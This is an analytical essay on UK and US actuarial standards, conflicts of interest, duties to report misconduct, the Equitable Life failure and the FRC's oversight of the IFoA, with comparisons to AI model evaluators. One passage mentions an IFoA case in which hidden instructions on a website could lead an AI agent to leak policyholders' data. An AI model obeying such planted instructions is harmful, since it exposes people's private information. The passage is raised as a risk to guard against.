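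The decision whether to have work reviewed depends on factors such as how difficult the work is, how much judgement it needs and what would happen if it were wrong. The review should happen early enough to change the conclusions. A member who decides against a review must be able to justify that decision, although the IFoA does not strictly require a written record.

"Independent" is weaker here than it may sound. The IFoA's guidance on the standard, *Review of Actuarial Work* (2026), accepts that a colleague from another team at the same firm can be independent enough. The reviewer does not have to be an actuary. In one case study, a self-employed consultant worries that paying for a review would use up too much of his fee. The guidance suggests that he could charge the client extra. If he is using a well-established method, the client's own actuaries could review the work instead, even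 though the guidance warns elsewhere that a client's interests may bias a review. If he can't find a suitable reviewer, he should reconsider whether to take the job.

The guidance also warns against superficial "tick box" reviews and points out that a junior reviewer may be reluctant to challenge a senior colleague. APS X2 leaves members and their firms to deal with these weaknesses. An IFoA review in 2017 and 2018 found that members understood the standard and were applying it appropriately. But the IFoA was assessing its own rule, and people can follow a review procedure without catching many errors.

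### The American standards

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board has dozens of ASOPs, which cover both particular kinds of work and general subjects. The closest counterparts to the main parts of TAS 100 are ASOP No. 56, on modelling, and ASOP No. 41, on communications.

Under ASOP No. 56, actuaries have to satisfy themselves that a model suits its intended purpose, and disclose its important limitations. If someone else built the model, actuaries should make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of how it works, what it depends on and where it is weak, and should disclose how far they relied on it. British actuaries "must" understand any model they use, including one they bought, although they can decide how deeply they need to understand it.

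Under ASOP No. 41, an actuarial report should be clear enough for another actuary qualified in the same field to judge whether the work is reasonable. TAS 100 applies a similar test to the actuary's documentation, which the client may never see, and puts more weight on whether the client can understand the report itself.

American actuaries can depart from the guidance in an ASOP and still comply with the standard, as long as they disclose what they did differently, why, and with what effect. British actuaries can similarly depart from the FRC's "should" statements, but not from its mandatory principles. In both countries, an actuary who disagrees with an assumption the client has chosen handles the disagreement mainly through disclosure.

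### When AI does part of the work

Actuaries increasingly use machine learning to set prices and estimate claims, and some use chatbots to draft or check advice, so the FRC (2024) revised its guidance on models in October 2024. TAS 100 covers any model an actuary uses in technical actuarial work, including AI models, models bought from another company and open-source code.

The hardest requirement to meet is understanding the model. An actuary can follow a chain ladder calculation line by line, but a neural network may have too many connected parts for that. The FRC accepts indirect methods, such as changing one input at a time and seeing how the prediction changes. These methods are approximate, so the actuary has to consider their limitations. If the actuary still cannot understand the model, they may be unable to comply with TAS 100 and may need to reconsider using the model.

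In one of the FRC's examples, an actuary chooses a model to price motor insurance. The actuary compares the insurer's existing model with four more complex ones and recommends the least accurate of the four, which is still more accurate than the existing model and just as easy to explain. The actuary rejects the most accurate model because it is harder to explain, and the committee that has to approve the model needs to be comfortable with how it works.

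In another example, an insurer considers replacing the chain ladder with a neural network. The actuary tests the network on data it was not trained on, records the choices made in building it, and trains the committee that will decide whether to use it. An expert in reserving and an expert in machine learning review the work. When the actuary later lets the model update itself as new claims arrive, they limit how far its results can move before someone investigates, set conditions for stopping the updates, and keep a way to restore an earlier version.

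These examples are about models that predict numbers. The American Academy of Actuaries has a separate paper on generative AI, reprinted in Contingencies as *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI*. It distinguishes systems that produce new text or images from those that forecast from past data. The FRC notes that generative AI may need different checks from those in its neural network example.

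In a May 2026 case study in the IFoA's guidance, a finance director wants a generative AI tool to check data and set assumptions for an insurer's quarterly valuation. The director argues that the tool "can be trusted" once it has been tested, so the insurer can also save on review. The IFoA replies that the head of the actuarial team remains responsible for the work whether she uses generative AI, a spreadsheet or a pocket calculator, and that she still has to decide whether someone should review it.

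The IFoA's non-mandatory *Ethical and professional guidance on Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers some awkward cases. In one, a reserving manager has a neural network that produces reserves about 10% lower than the usual methods. The finance director is sceptical, partly because earlier reviews have often ended with reserves going up. The IFoA suggests running both methods side by side for a while, getting a peer review, and asking whether expert judgement would support the lower figure without the model. In another case, the chief actuary of a life insurer wants an AI agent to collect data, analyse claims and draft reports. The IFoA raises the risk that hidden instructions on a website could make the agent leak policyholders' details. It also worries that junior actuaries will lose the practice they need to spot the agent's mistakes.

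Actuaries can also use AI to help review work. The IFoA thinks this may be valid if they explain the AI's limitations, but adds that a person may also need to be involved. APS X2 defines a review as involving "at least one other individual", so an actuary who has only a chatbot check a report has probably not had it reviewed.

### Better reports or better estimates?

An actuary can follow TAS 100 closely and still produce a poor estimate. One actuary could defend a ratio of 1.40 for Hardy's insurer and another 1.50. Their reserves would be 19% apart, and both reports could comply if each actuary gave good reasons and disclosed the alternatives. The FRC's list of expectations for communications is also much longer than its list for any other principle. Critics can fairly say that standards like this do more to improve how actuaries report their estimates than to improve the estimates themselves.

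While the FRC was consulting on the current version of TAS 100, the IFoA (2022) made a related criticism, calling the standard "misconceived" and asking the FRC to withdraw it. The IFoA argued that judgement and communication are not technical actuarial matters and that the Actuaries' Code already covers them. It preferred standards for specific, high-risk work. It also said the broad definition of technical actuarial work was leading some members to resign to escape the rules. The IFoA had an interest in this argument, because it wanted to keep general professional regulation for itself, but it also had direct experience of enforcing the standard.

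The FRC went ahead with the new version, which it said addressed known gaps in the quality of actuarial work, and kept the principles on judgement and communication. Its decision on age in TAS 310 shows that it would rather make actuaries explain an omission to decision-makers than prescribe an answer that may not suit every scheme. Many practitioners agree. The Society of Pension Professionals (2026) asked the FRC to preserve professional judgement and avoid unnecessary procedure, though its members would bear the cost of stricter rules.

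For claims reserves, the FRC has the better argument. A rule that everyone must use the nine-year average would make estimates more consistent, but it would force the actuary who knew about the staff shortage to report a number they believed was too low. Under TAS 100, the actuary can use that knowledge and has to explain it. An auditor can then question the choice, and a year later anyone with the report can compare the estimate with what the insurer paid.

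Disclosure only works if somebody competent reads the report and is willing to object. An insurer has auditors and a regulator to do this, but a small pension scheme's trustees may not know which assumption to question. More disclosure won't help them much. A requirement to use the same assumptions for two purposes, as in TAS 310, protects them better because it removes one way for an actuary to reach a convenient answer.

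The duty to explain can also change the answer, and not always for the better. The actuary in the FRC's motor insurance example gave up some accuracy for a model the committee could understand. That may well be a good trade, since people are more likely to notice when a model they understand goes wrong. But the FRC has not measured the results of such trades. Its impact assessment for TAS 310 lists better-informed decisions and public confidence among the benefits, but does not estimate how much more accurate actuaries' figures will be.

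## The Actuaries' Code: conflicts of interest and the duty to speak up

If a finance director insists on a ratio of 1.33, the actuary can comply with TAS 100 by disclosing it. The Actuaries' Code governs whether the actuary should accept the ratio at all. The IFoA's current version, *The Actuaries' Code* (2025), took effect on 25 September 2025 and binds all members worldwide, including students and retired members. It covers everything they do in an actuarial role and any other conduct that could reasonably reflect on the profession.

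| Principle | What members have to do |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Be honest, respect everyone, and never bully, victimise or harass anyone. They should respect confidentiality. |
| Competence and care | Have the knowledge and skill for the job, keep them up to date, meet the user's needs, and consider whether another specialist is needed. |
| Impartiality | Keep bias, conflicts of interest and other people's influence from compromising their judgement, or reasonably appearing to. |
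| Compliance | Follow the law and professional rules, and tell the IFoA about their own criminal convictions, court findings of dishonesty and adverse rulings by regulators. |
| Speaking up | Report apparent misconduct by other members, and warn users about substantial problems with their own work. They should also challenge unethical or unlawful behaviour. |
| Communication | Be clear, prompt and accurate, and take responsibility for their work. They should correct a user's misunderstanding if it could matter. |

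In the Code, as in the FRC's standards, "must" is mandatory, but members can depart from a "should" if they can justify it. Members "must" report another member's misconduct and "should" respect confidentiality.

The 2025 amendments reworded the duty of respect and banned bullying, victimisation and harassment. They also added that members should speak up for people who are treated unfairly or excluded unreasonably. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries held two formal consultations and a final round of comments before finalising them. The rules on conflicts and on reporting misconduct stayed the same.

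The IFoA's *Guidance to support the principles and amplifications in the Actuaries' Code* (2025) states that members have no specific obligation to consider the public interest in their work. The IFoA expects them to serve the public interest by following the Code. Policyholders and pensioners therefore depend on the Code's particular duties, above all the duties to be impartial and to speak up.

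### Finding and managing a conflict

The IFoA's guidance borrows a test for bias from English case law. The test is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, so an actuary accused of it can't just reply that they felt impartial.

Actuaries must take reasonable steps to find conflicts of interest, which may come from their own finances, their employer's commercial aims or another client. The IFoA suggests they first list everyone with an interest in the work, including themselves, then consider whether those interests would make it hard to stay objective. In a large firm, checking for conflicts usually involves emailing colleagues or searching a database of clients.

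Suppose the actuary at Hardy's insurer gets a bonus linked to profit. Using 1.33 instead of the average ratio would cut the reserve by roughly 800 and raise the year's profit before tax by the same amount. The IFoA's guidance lists this kind of conflict as an example, along with pressure from management to hold reserves down.

Actuaries who find a conflict normally have to explain it to the user. They might then get the user's consent, arrange an independent peer review, change how they are paid, or have separate teams advise clients with opposing interests. The IFoA encourages them to record their reasons for carrying on. If they can't manage the conflict, or can't dispel a reasonable appearance of one, they must turn down the work or stop.

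Firms often rely on information barriers, which keep one team's files away from another. The IFoA's *Conflicts of interest*, a supplement on UK law, warns that courts look at whether a barrier works in practice. In a case involving the law firm Freshfields, the court rejected a barrier because so many people already had the confidential information. The supplement also says that professionals generally have to tell a client everything relevant to the client's matter. An actuary with two opposed clients may therefore have a duty to tell one client something they must keep confidential for the other.

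### When the client pays

The Code lets actuaries accept payment from the organisation whose finances they are judging, but the IFoA treats that payment as a pressure for them to manage. A small budget is no excuse for incomplete advice, so an actuary may have to refuse a job if the client won't pay enough for it to be done properly. The IFoA also recognises in its guidance that a client who dislikes sound advice may take other business away from the actuary's firm.

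The rules are stricter for pensions. Trustees usually want cautious assumptions and more money in the scheme, while the sponsoring employer often wants to pay in less. Under the IFoA's *APS P1* (2023), a scheme actuary should presume that personally advising the employer on funding as well would create an irreconcilable conflict, and can depart from this presumption only in exceptional cases. The IFoA had considered banning scheme actuaries from acting for both sides, but consultation responses indicated that a ban would be impractical and disproportionate.

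The presumption still allows a colleague at the same firm to advise the employer, so the firm can earn fees from both sides. In that case the scheme actuary must agree a written plan with the trustees and the employer. The employer must waive any confidentiality the actuary owes it, as far as needed to protect the trustees' interests. The plan must also let the trustees keep their actuary if the firm can no longer advise both.

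When trustees replace their actuary, the outgoing actuary must give the new one whatever is relevant to the job, including information about any reports to the Pensions Regulator. This makes it harder for trustees to escape an awkward opinion by hiring someone who hasn't heard about it. AI evaluators could easily copy this rule if their contracts allowed them to talk to their successors.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

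Suppose a junior actuary at Hardy's insurer discovers that the chief actuary used 1.33 to please the finance director and left the required warning out of the report to the board. Both actuaries are IFoA members.

The junior would normally first raise the concern with the chief actuary, who may have an innocent explanation, or with another colleague. If the junior had significant involvement in the work, they must also take reasonable steps to make sure the board finds out. The IFoA adds that it would be wrong to bury such a warning in a 20-page report.

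If the chief actuary's conduct still looks like misconduct or a material breach of the rules, the junior must report it to the IFoA as soon as reasonably possible. A member may decide that a breach was immaterial if, for example, it happened only once, it did no harm, it is easy to put right and the person responsible promptly admitted it. Deliberately hiding a warning from a board would be hard to excuse on those grounds. Members who decide against reporting must be ready to justify that decision, and unreasonable delay in reporting can itself lead to an investigation.

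The junior can skip the first conversation if it would be too difficult, for instance because the firm's only other actuary is their boss. In rare cases they should avoid it, such as when it would tip off a money launderer or lead someone to destroy evidence.

Members should also report unethical or unlawful behaviour to the relevant regulator if it carries a significant risk of materially affecting outcomes, even when no law requires them to. They need reasonable cause for their belief, not just a suspicion. The IFoA accepts that speaking up can damage a career, and says members will sometimes have to do it anyway. It offers a confidential helpdesk, and the organisation Protect runs an advice line for UK members.

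The IFoA warns, however, that the law may not protect a report made to the IFoA, and advises members to consider legal advice if a report would reveal confidential information. The junior could therefore face a legal claim for making a report that the Code may require.

### The laws behind the duty

Parliament has gone further for reports to regulators. Section 70 of the Pensions Act 2004 applies to trustees, employers and professional advisers, among others. They must report to the Pensions Regulator in writing if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a legal duty relevant to running a pension scheme, and that the breach is likely to be of material significance to the regulator. Making the report does not breach any other duty, such as confidentiality, but legal privilege still applies. Anyone who fails to report without a reasonable excuse can face a civil penalty.

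The Pensions Regulator's *Who must report* (2024) names scheme actuaries among the advisers with this duty. The regulator interprets "administration" broadly enough to include funding and investment, and expects people to report breaches outside their own role too. Employment law protects employees who blow the whistle to the regulator.

For insurance, the main provision is section 342 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which covers actuaries appointed under a statutory provision. They breach no duty by giving a regulator information or an opinion, even if the regulator hasn't asked for it, as long as they act in good faith and reasonably believe it is relevant to the regulator's work.

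Section 342 also allows the Treasury to make reporting compulsory, which it did in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Actuaries) Regulations 2003*. As originally made, these require an appointed actuary to tell the regulator about any breach that may be materially significant to it, and any information that may bear on whether the insurer still meets the conditions for its authorisation. In long-term insurance, such as life insurance, the actuary must also report a significant risk that a fund will be unable to meet its liabilities, or that the insurer is failing to take reasonable account of policyholders' interests. The junior actuary in the example would have no such duty or protection under section 342, because they hold no statutory appointment.

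The IFoA used to have its own standard summarising these obligations, but decided to withdraw it from 23 January 2026. The legal duties still apply. According to the IFoA's *Actuarial Profession Standard (APS) L2 is being withdrawn* (2025), the reasons were that the standard duplicated the law and that no significant issues had arisen since 2011. That record may mean that actuaries report when they should, or that failures to report seldom come to light.

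### The American duty to report

American actuaries have a similar duty under Precept 13 of their Code of Professional Conduct. An actuary who knows of an apparent, unresolved, material violation by another actuary should consider discussing it with that actuary. If they don't discuss it, or the discussion doesn't resolve it, the first actuary must report the violation to the ABCD, the US disciplinary board.

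The American duty to report ends if a conversation resolves the violation. The UK Code has no such exemption. Precept 13 also makes an exception where a report would break the law or reveal confidential information, which most actuarial work contains. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Everyone Plays a Part* gives the example of an actuary who takes over a pension plan and finds a serious error by the previous actuary. The new actuary may have to ask the client for permission to report it, or describe the faulty method without revealing anything confidential.

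The Academy suspects that some actuaries don't report apparent violations of the code. Actuaries, including some who work for regulators, say they "frequently" see work that appears to break it, yet the number of cases reported each year has generally not risen. Fear of being sued may be part of the reason, although the Academy found only one lawsuit against an actuary who had reported another, and the court threw it out.

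ABCD's *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026) shows that 31 of the 114 requests for guidance in 2025 involved Precept 13, including questions about confidential information and anonymous complaints. None of the 24 inquiries open during the year involved an alleged failure to report, compared with 13 such allegations in 2021 (ABCD, 2022) and three in 2023 (ABCD, 2025). Actuaries clearly take the duty seriously enough to ask about it, but these figures can't show how many saw a violation and didn't report it, because nobody can complain about a failure to report until they discover it.

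### What an AI evaluator can say

AI evaluators usually have to sign a confidential contract to get deeper access to a model, and they can then publish only what the contract allows. Suppose that a week before launch, an evaluator finds that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, but the developer plans to describe it as low-risk. The evaluator can object privately. If the developer goes ahead anyway, the evaluator could be sued for publishing the result, and the developer can deny the evaluator access to its next model without giving a reason.

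Whistleblower laws in force in 2026 mostly protect employees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars developers from using contracts to prevent employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This part of the Act does not protect outside evaluators, because they are not the developer's employees.

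The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers workers, including some contractors and agency staff, and voids any term in an agreement with their employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. A testing firm's employee may be safe from dismissal after properly reporting a developer's wrongdoing. But the Act does not void the firm's agreement with the developer or require the developer to keep working with the firm.

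EU law gives outsiders more protection. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. It covers self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Someone who reports through the proper channels is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach. The directive would not cover a report of an alarming test result that breaks no EU rule.

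A code for evaluators could, without any new law, require them to disclose who paid for an evaluation, who controlled access and who approved the final text. It could also forbid them to sign an agreement that stops them from telling a government body about a serious danger, much as APS P1 makes the employer waive confidentiality in advance. An evaluator who insists on such a waiver alone may lose the job to a competitor who doesn't, but developers would find it harder to avoid the waiver if every reputable evaluator had to insist on it.

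Evaluators would still have less bargaining power than actuaries. Many insurers and pension schemes need an actuary by law, whereas a developer can usually launch a model without any outside evaluation. The voluntary code of ethics planned for AI assurance in Britain would not change that.

### Can a code override a contract?

Sceptics object that a duty to speak up is worthless to an evaluator who has promised to keep quiet, because a professional body can't cancel a contract between two other parties. This is largely right about codes. The IFoA tells members that they can't contract out of the Code, but this only means that it may discipline them for obeying a gagging clause. A court could still hold them to the clause. According to the IFoA's guidance, courts usually favour honest disclosures to an appropriate body in the public interest, but few evaluators would want to rely on that against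 a large developer's lawyers.

Actuaries are in a better position because Parliament changed the law. Section 70 and section 342 override confidentiality, yet insurers and pension schemes still share their data with actuaries, probably in part because the protection is narrow. It covers reports to a regulator and gives an actuary no right to disclose a client's secrets to the press or the public.

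A similar law for AI evaluators would need to name a public body to receive reports and define which findings are serious enough to report. Defining those findings is harder than it was for pensions, where an adviser can usually identify a broken legal duty. An evaluator may have only a worrying test result, so a law modelled on section 70 would miss many of the cases that matter most. Section 342 is a better model because it protects an actuary who gives the regulator an opinion on anything relevant to its functions, even if nobody has broken a rule.

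## Who supervises the profession: the Financial Reporting Council and its agreement with the Institute

Until the mid-2000s, British actuaries wrote their own technical standards and regulated themselves. The government ended this after the near-collapse of Equitable Life, a large life insurer that actuaries had run. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) then took over the technical standards and began to oversee the profession, under an agreement with the Institute that either side can still leave at six months' notice.

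### How Equitable Life failed

Equitable was a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so it had no shareholders to ask for more money. Until 1988 it sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, a promise that savers could turn their fund into a yearly income at a fixed rate when they retired. The guarantee cost little while interest rates were high. In the 1990s interest rates fell and people were living longer, so the same fund bought less income elsewhere than Equitable had guaranteed.

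Equitable responded by cutting the final bonus, a discretionary sum it added to each policy at retirement, for anyone who used the guarantee. Suppose a saver's fund with the full bonus was £100,000, the guaranteed rate was 10% a year and the market rate was 8%. The guarantee should have given the saver £10,000 a year. But the smaller bonus reduced the fund to £80,000, and 10% of that was £8,000, no more than a saver without a guarantee received from £100,000 at the market rate.

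Policyholders objected, and their dispute, the Hyman case, reached the House of Lords, which was then the UK's highest court. In July 2000, the judges ruled that Equitable could not use its bonuses to cancel out the guarantees. Honouring the guarantees would cost about £1.5 billion, and Equitable had little spare capital after years of generous bonuses. It put itself up for sale, failed to find a buyer, and closed to new business on 8 December 2000. About 800,000 people lost money, according to Accountancy Age's *Penrose blames former Equitable management*.

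The profession first responded by investigating itself. *Lessons from the U.K* (Rugland, 2002) records that the profession set up a committee on 21 December, less than two weeks after the closure, to consider whether its standards needed changing. Roger Corley, a former president of the Institute of Actuaries, chaired it. The Corley Committee (2001) concentrated on professional guidance, as its instructions required. Equitable called the result a whitewash and said it was surprised that the inquiry had "shied away from discussing culpability", according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Equitable attacks actuaries report*. The company had its own reasons for wanting individuals blamed, since its new board later sued 15 former directors. But an inquiry set up and led by the profession was unlikely to satisfy people who had lost their pensions.

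### The Penrose inquiry and the Morris Review

The government's inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Penrose, took 30 months and produced 818 pages. *Equitable author of own misfortune with culture of manipulation and concealment* (Griffiths, 2004) reported that Penrose criticised almost everyone closely connected with Equitable, including its board and regulators. He put most of the blame on the former management and found that the board had left a damaging bonus policy unchecked.

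A chief actuary is supposed to warn the people running an insurer when they promise more than it can afford. At Equitable, Roy Ranson was both chief actuary and chief executive until 1997, so he was responsible for warning himself. Penrose described him as "manipulative", according to The Independent.

Penrose accepted that hindsight had inevitably shaped many of the findings, in a passage that ministers read to the Commons (Hansard, 2004). The economist John Kay went further, arguing that people at Equitable were mainly unlucky compared with many others in finance, and that Penrose was wrong to see tighter regulation as the answer. State supervision had not saved the policyholders, and by 2008 another official report had found that the regulators failed them too (Insurance Regulation & Accounting, *Regulators "failed" Equitable's policyholders*). But the profession had allowed one person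 to hold both of the top jobs, which luck doesn't explain.

In March 2004 the government asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession. In the *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (Morris, 2005), he saw no reason to doubt that the overwhelming majority of actuaries were dedicated and skilled. He therefore mainly recommended changes to regulation, with the FRC taking over technical standards and overseeing the profession, which would keep its exams, its ethical code and most of its disciplinary work. The Treasury then asked the FRC to take on both roles.

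Morris had also asked what individual actuaries owe to the public. The English and Scottish professional bodies, which then called themselves the Actuarial Profession and later merged into the IFoA, replied that a clear answer would be one of the most critical results of the review. Twenty years later, the IFoA tells members in its guidance that they have no specific obligation to consider the public interest.

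### The 2014 memorandum

The current memorandum of understanding between the FRC and the IFoA, which took effect on 23 July 2014, divides the work as follows.

| Job | Who does it | What the other body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | FRC | The IFoA comments on drafts, and can issue optional technical guidance if the FRC agrees |
| Ethical standards | IFoA | The FRC can set its own in limited circumstances |
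| Exams, professional development and monitoring | IFoA | The FRC oversees the IFoA's regulatory work and makes recommendations |
| Discipline | IFoA | The FRC takes cases that raise important public-interest issues in the UK, under a separate agreement |

The FRC can set ethical rules if the IFoA agrees. It can also set them without agreement if it reasonably concludes that the IFoA's existing and proposed rules will not adequately address the UK public interest. It must first give its reasons and allow the IFoA a reasonable opportunity to respond or fix the problem. For example, the IFoA decided against banning scheme actuaries from advising both the trustees and the employer. The FRC could impose a ban if it concluded that the IFoA's weaker rule did not adequately address the public interest, but the IFoA would first have a chance to tighten its own rule.

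When the FRC makes a recommendation about how the IFoA regulates its members, the IFoA must either carry it out within a reasonable time or explain in writing why it won't, and that explanation will be published. The IFoA must also share relevant information with the FRC and give it early notice of regulatory changes.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) agreed to give six months' notice before ending their arrangement, "as a matter of practicality and courtesy". Under the disciplinary rule attached to their memorandum, a breach of FRC standards counts towards misconduct only while a memorandum is in force. The IFoA has since replaced its disciplinary scheme, but the FRC still relies on the IFoA to make members follow the technical standards.

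### The plan for a law

In 2018 the government asked Sir John Kingman, a former civil servant, to review the FRC after several large companies collapsed and people lost confidence in their auditors. The government then proposed replacing the FRC with a regulator created by statute, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA). In March 2021 it included actuaries in the plan (Stapleton, *Regulation of actuarial profession to be overhauled as part of BEIS reforms*).

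Actuaries took up eight of the 232 pages. Gilpin, the IFoA's head of regulatory policy, pointed out in the blog post *New actuarial regulation proposals welcome* that actuaries were included because the FRC was being replaced, not because of any particular problem with their work. The Association of Consulting Actuaries thought the existing system was generally accepted to be working, according to Actuarial Post's *ACA cautions on regulatory reform of actuarial work*. The IFoA had reservations about a regulator focused on audit, but saw no obvious alternative and was content for ARGA to take over the FRC's role (IFoA (2021)).

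In May 2022 the government narrowed the plan. According to a Treasury answer published by Parallel Parliament, ARGA would fully regulate "public interest actuarial work", the work that could do the most harm if done badly. For other actuarial work, it could set technical standards but not monitor or enforce them. Actuarial Post's *IFoA welcomes proposals on a regulatory regime for actuaries* reports that the IFoA welcomed the response but worried that some rules would still bind its members and not outsiders doing the same work.

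The plan then stalled when the King's Speech in November 2023 included no timetable for it. Stapleton reported that month the IFoA's complaint that the delay left the industry in a "grey area of oversight". In February 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government still planned a draft Bill (Parallel Parliament's *Actuaries* (2025)). In September 2025 the IFoA's Regulatory Board listed preparing for the new law among its priorities for the coming year.

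A month later the government dropped the proposal for statutory regulation of actuaries. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, wrote to the FRC on 17 October 2025 and to the IFoA on 21 October. She said the Treasury would not proceed "at this time" (quoted in Wraight, 2026, *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*). The FRC, or whatever body succeeds it, would keep its existing jobs on a voluntary basis. The IFoA announced the decision in December 2025, but the Treasury did not publish the letters until 27 November 2026.

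### Why the IFoA was pleased, and who wasn't

The IFoA warned in *The future of UK actuarial regulation* (2025) that a law could have increased costs for members and their employers and made the profession less competitive, but it did not estimate the cost. Lord Currie, who chairs the IFoA Board, added that the institute had not opposed the principle but had worried about how a law would define actuarial work.

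Actuarial work is hard to define in law. TAS 100 covers work that a client could reasonably take for actuarial work. That test is workable in a professional standard but too vague for a law that might penalise someone who has never joined the IFoA. The government could have listed the reserved roles and a few other tasks instead, at the risk of leaving out some work that mattered.

The IFoA's account of its own position is less convincing. The IFoA's *Professional standards*, part of its latest annual report, credits a steering group with working for several years to persuade the government of the harm that legislation could do. According to the IFoA's *UK review of actuarial regulation*, the group included the chair of the Regulatory Board. The IFoA presents the outcome as successful advocacy for its members, and the chair, who is responsible for independent oversight, should have kept more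 distance from that campaign. This is so even though the chair may well have argued for the public inside the group.

In *HMT gives actuaries ten out of ten*, Tapper (2026), a pensions blogger and member of a defined benefit scheme, saw "a worrying sense of complacency" in the Treasury's letters. Tapper argued that schemes are handing their assets to insurers without a proper actuarial analysis of who gains and who loses, and wanted someone to press the IFoA and the FRC for more openness about the advice that trustees and employers receive. A statutory regulator might not have demanded that analysis either, but it would have answered to Parliament for its choice. The future of the voluntary system was instead settled in letters between a minister and the two bodies that run it.

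The strongest argument for a law comes from the IFoA's 2022 complaint about non-members. A voluntary agreement with the IFoA can't bind them, so that gap will now stay open. A law might not have closed it completely, but it could have applied the same rules to everyone doing the most important work.

### A new memorandum, still under discussion

Rigby asked the FRC to put the voluntary arrangement into effect with the IFoA and recognised that the two bodies might need to revise the memorandum. By early December 2026 neither appeared to have announced a new memorandum. In February the IFoA's Regulatory Board discussed "early-stage engagement" (*Regulatory Board Minutes*, 2026), and in July it received a confidential update. The published minutes do not record what the two sides disagree about.

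One likely subject is which work the technical standards should cover. In 2022 the IFoA thought they should apply only to public-interest work defined in legislation (IFoA (2022)). No such legislation is now coming, and Rigby's letters leave the FRC to decide the scope of standards that will apply to all IFoA members. The IFoA can still argue for a narrower scope, but the Treasury has given the FRC the stronger position.

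### What the FRC checks

In July 2026, the FRC reported on its supervision of the IFoA during 2025/26. Much of the work consisted of meetings. FRC staff discussed exams and invigilation with the IFoA, observed its Education Committee and Regulatory Board, and met quarterly with the team that reviews particular areas of actuarial work. The FRC also met people appointed to three senior posts, including the chair of the Regulatory Board, as part of a process for assessing candidates and giving the IFoA feedback. In addition to these meetings, staff tested a sample of practising certificate applications.

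The FRC concluded that the IFoA's regulatory framework was "operating effectively". It found no material backlog of disciplinary cases and no increase in complaints or serious enforcement action during 2025. It lists open requirements and recommendations for four accountancy bodies but none for the IFoA.

In May 2026 the IFoA's Regulatory Board considered a supervision letter from the FRC and agreed with the content of an action plan, but IFoA's *Regulatory Board Minutes* (2026) redact the discussion. Outsiders can therefore read the FRC's favourable conclusion but not what it asked the institute to improve. Three months earlier the Board had considered an FRC review of how professional bodies use management information. Members generally found it constructive and decided they had no formal duty to respond, but agreed to acknowledge it.

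The FRC's observer also doesn't sit in on every discussion. At the July 2026 meeting the observer joined after the update on the memorandum, which is understandable because the FRC was the other party to the negotiations. The attendance list in the IFoA's *Regulatory Board Minutes* (2026) shows that the observer also missed two later items, apparently those on the exam integrity review and on publishing penalties for exam misconduct. After five years of exams without invigilators, these were two of the discussions most worth observing, though the IFoA may have briefed the FRC separately.

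### The Regulatory Board

The IFoA's Regulatory Board oversees standards, practising certificates, discipline and exams. Six of its 12 seats are for "independent (lay)" members. These include the chair, the chair of the Disciplinary Committee, and the IFoA's General Counsel or someone the General Counsel nominates. The General Counsel may not be an actuary, but works for the IFoA and so is not really independent of it. Without that seat, outsiders hold five of the 12 seats.

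A separate appointments committee chooses most of the Board's members. A meeting needs at least four actuaries and four lay members, so neither group can take decisions alone. The Board approves the regulatory programme independently of the IFoA's elected Council, but "subject always to the IFoA Strategy".

Some lay members of the IFoA Regulatory Board know regulation well. Neil Buckley, who chaired it until 2025, had run the body that oversees legal regulators in England and Wales. His successor, Sam Younger, had led both the Electoral Commission and the Charity Commission (Actuarial Post, *Sam Younger appointed as IFoA Regulatory Board Chair*).

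The minutes also show members challenging the institute's staff. In July 2026 the staff wanted to sample about 40% fewer reflective practice discussions each year. Members asked whether this was because the scheme had matured or because resources were short. They approved the cut but asked the staff to monitor its effects. They declined to support voluntary practising certificates for other high-risk work without further study. They also insisted that the staff consult them before making significant changes to exams.

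The Board's own administration has been weaker. It never produced its annual report for 2023–24, which the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) attributed to "oversight during the reporting cycle". It covered the missing year in a two-year report and said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat. The lapse was minor, but the IFoA expects its members to meet deadlines and document their work, and a body that checks others should do the same. By July 2026 the Board had also not fully reviewed its terms of reference since the IFoA reorganised its governance in 2024.

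### What oversight by consent can enforce

The FRC lacks the legal authority over actuaries that it has over auditors. The law makes it responsible for audit regulation, and it has a range of enforcement powers if a recognised audit body fails in its duties. It used this authority in 2026, when it found that the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) was taking too long over audit disciplinary cases and required it to submit a detailed action plan by 29 May, assess the risk of every overdue case and report back by the end of June.

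The FRC can't withdraw the IFoA's recognition because none exists, and under the memorandum it can only recommend improvements. If the IFoA refused to invigilate its exams again, the FRC could make it publish its reasons but could not order it to hire exam centres.

The FRC has more control over actuaries' work than over the IFoA. It writes the technical standards itself, can override the ethical ones, and can bring its own disciplinary cases. These powers also come from the agreement, but while it lasts the FRC doesn't need the IFoA's approval each time it uses them.

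The IFoA has good reasons to stay in the agreement. Its royal charter commits it to the public interest, so leaving would be embarrassing, and it would also give the government a reason to revive the proposed law it has just dropped. The IFoA's board minutes from February describe progress on the memorandum as essential to keeping each side's role clear (IFoA, 2026). But legislation would be slow to follow if the IFoA did leave. It could leave in six months, and the government spent seven years on its plan for a law without passing it.

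The FRC's oversight therefore depends heavily on goodwill. In late 2023, when the FRC had a new chief executive, the Regulatory Board's chair wrote in the IFoA's *Chair's update* of "the resetting of the relationship", which suggests it had been strained. A good relationship helps the FRC learn about problems early, but it can also make the FRC reluctant to criticise the Institute in public. The redacted minutes make it hard for outsiders to tell which effect is stronger.

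The arrangement works best when the IFoA already accepts that something is wrong and needs prompting to fix it, and is much weaker when the institute would lose money or members by fixing the problem. For example, there is no public record of the FRC forcing the IFoA to end its unsupervised exams.

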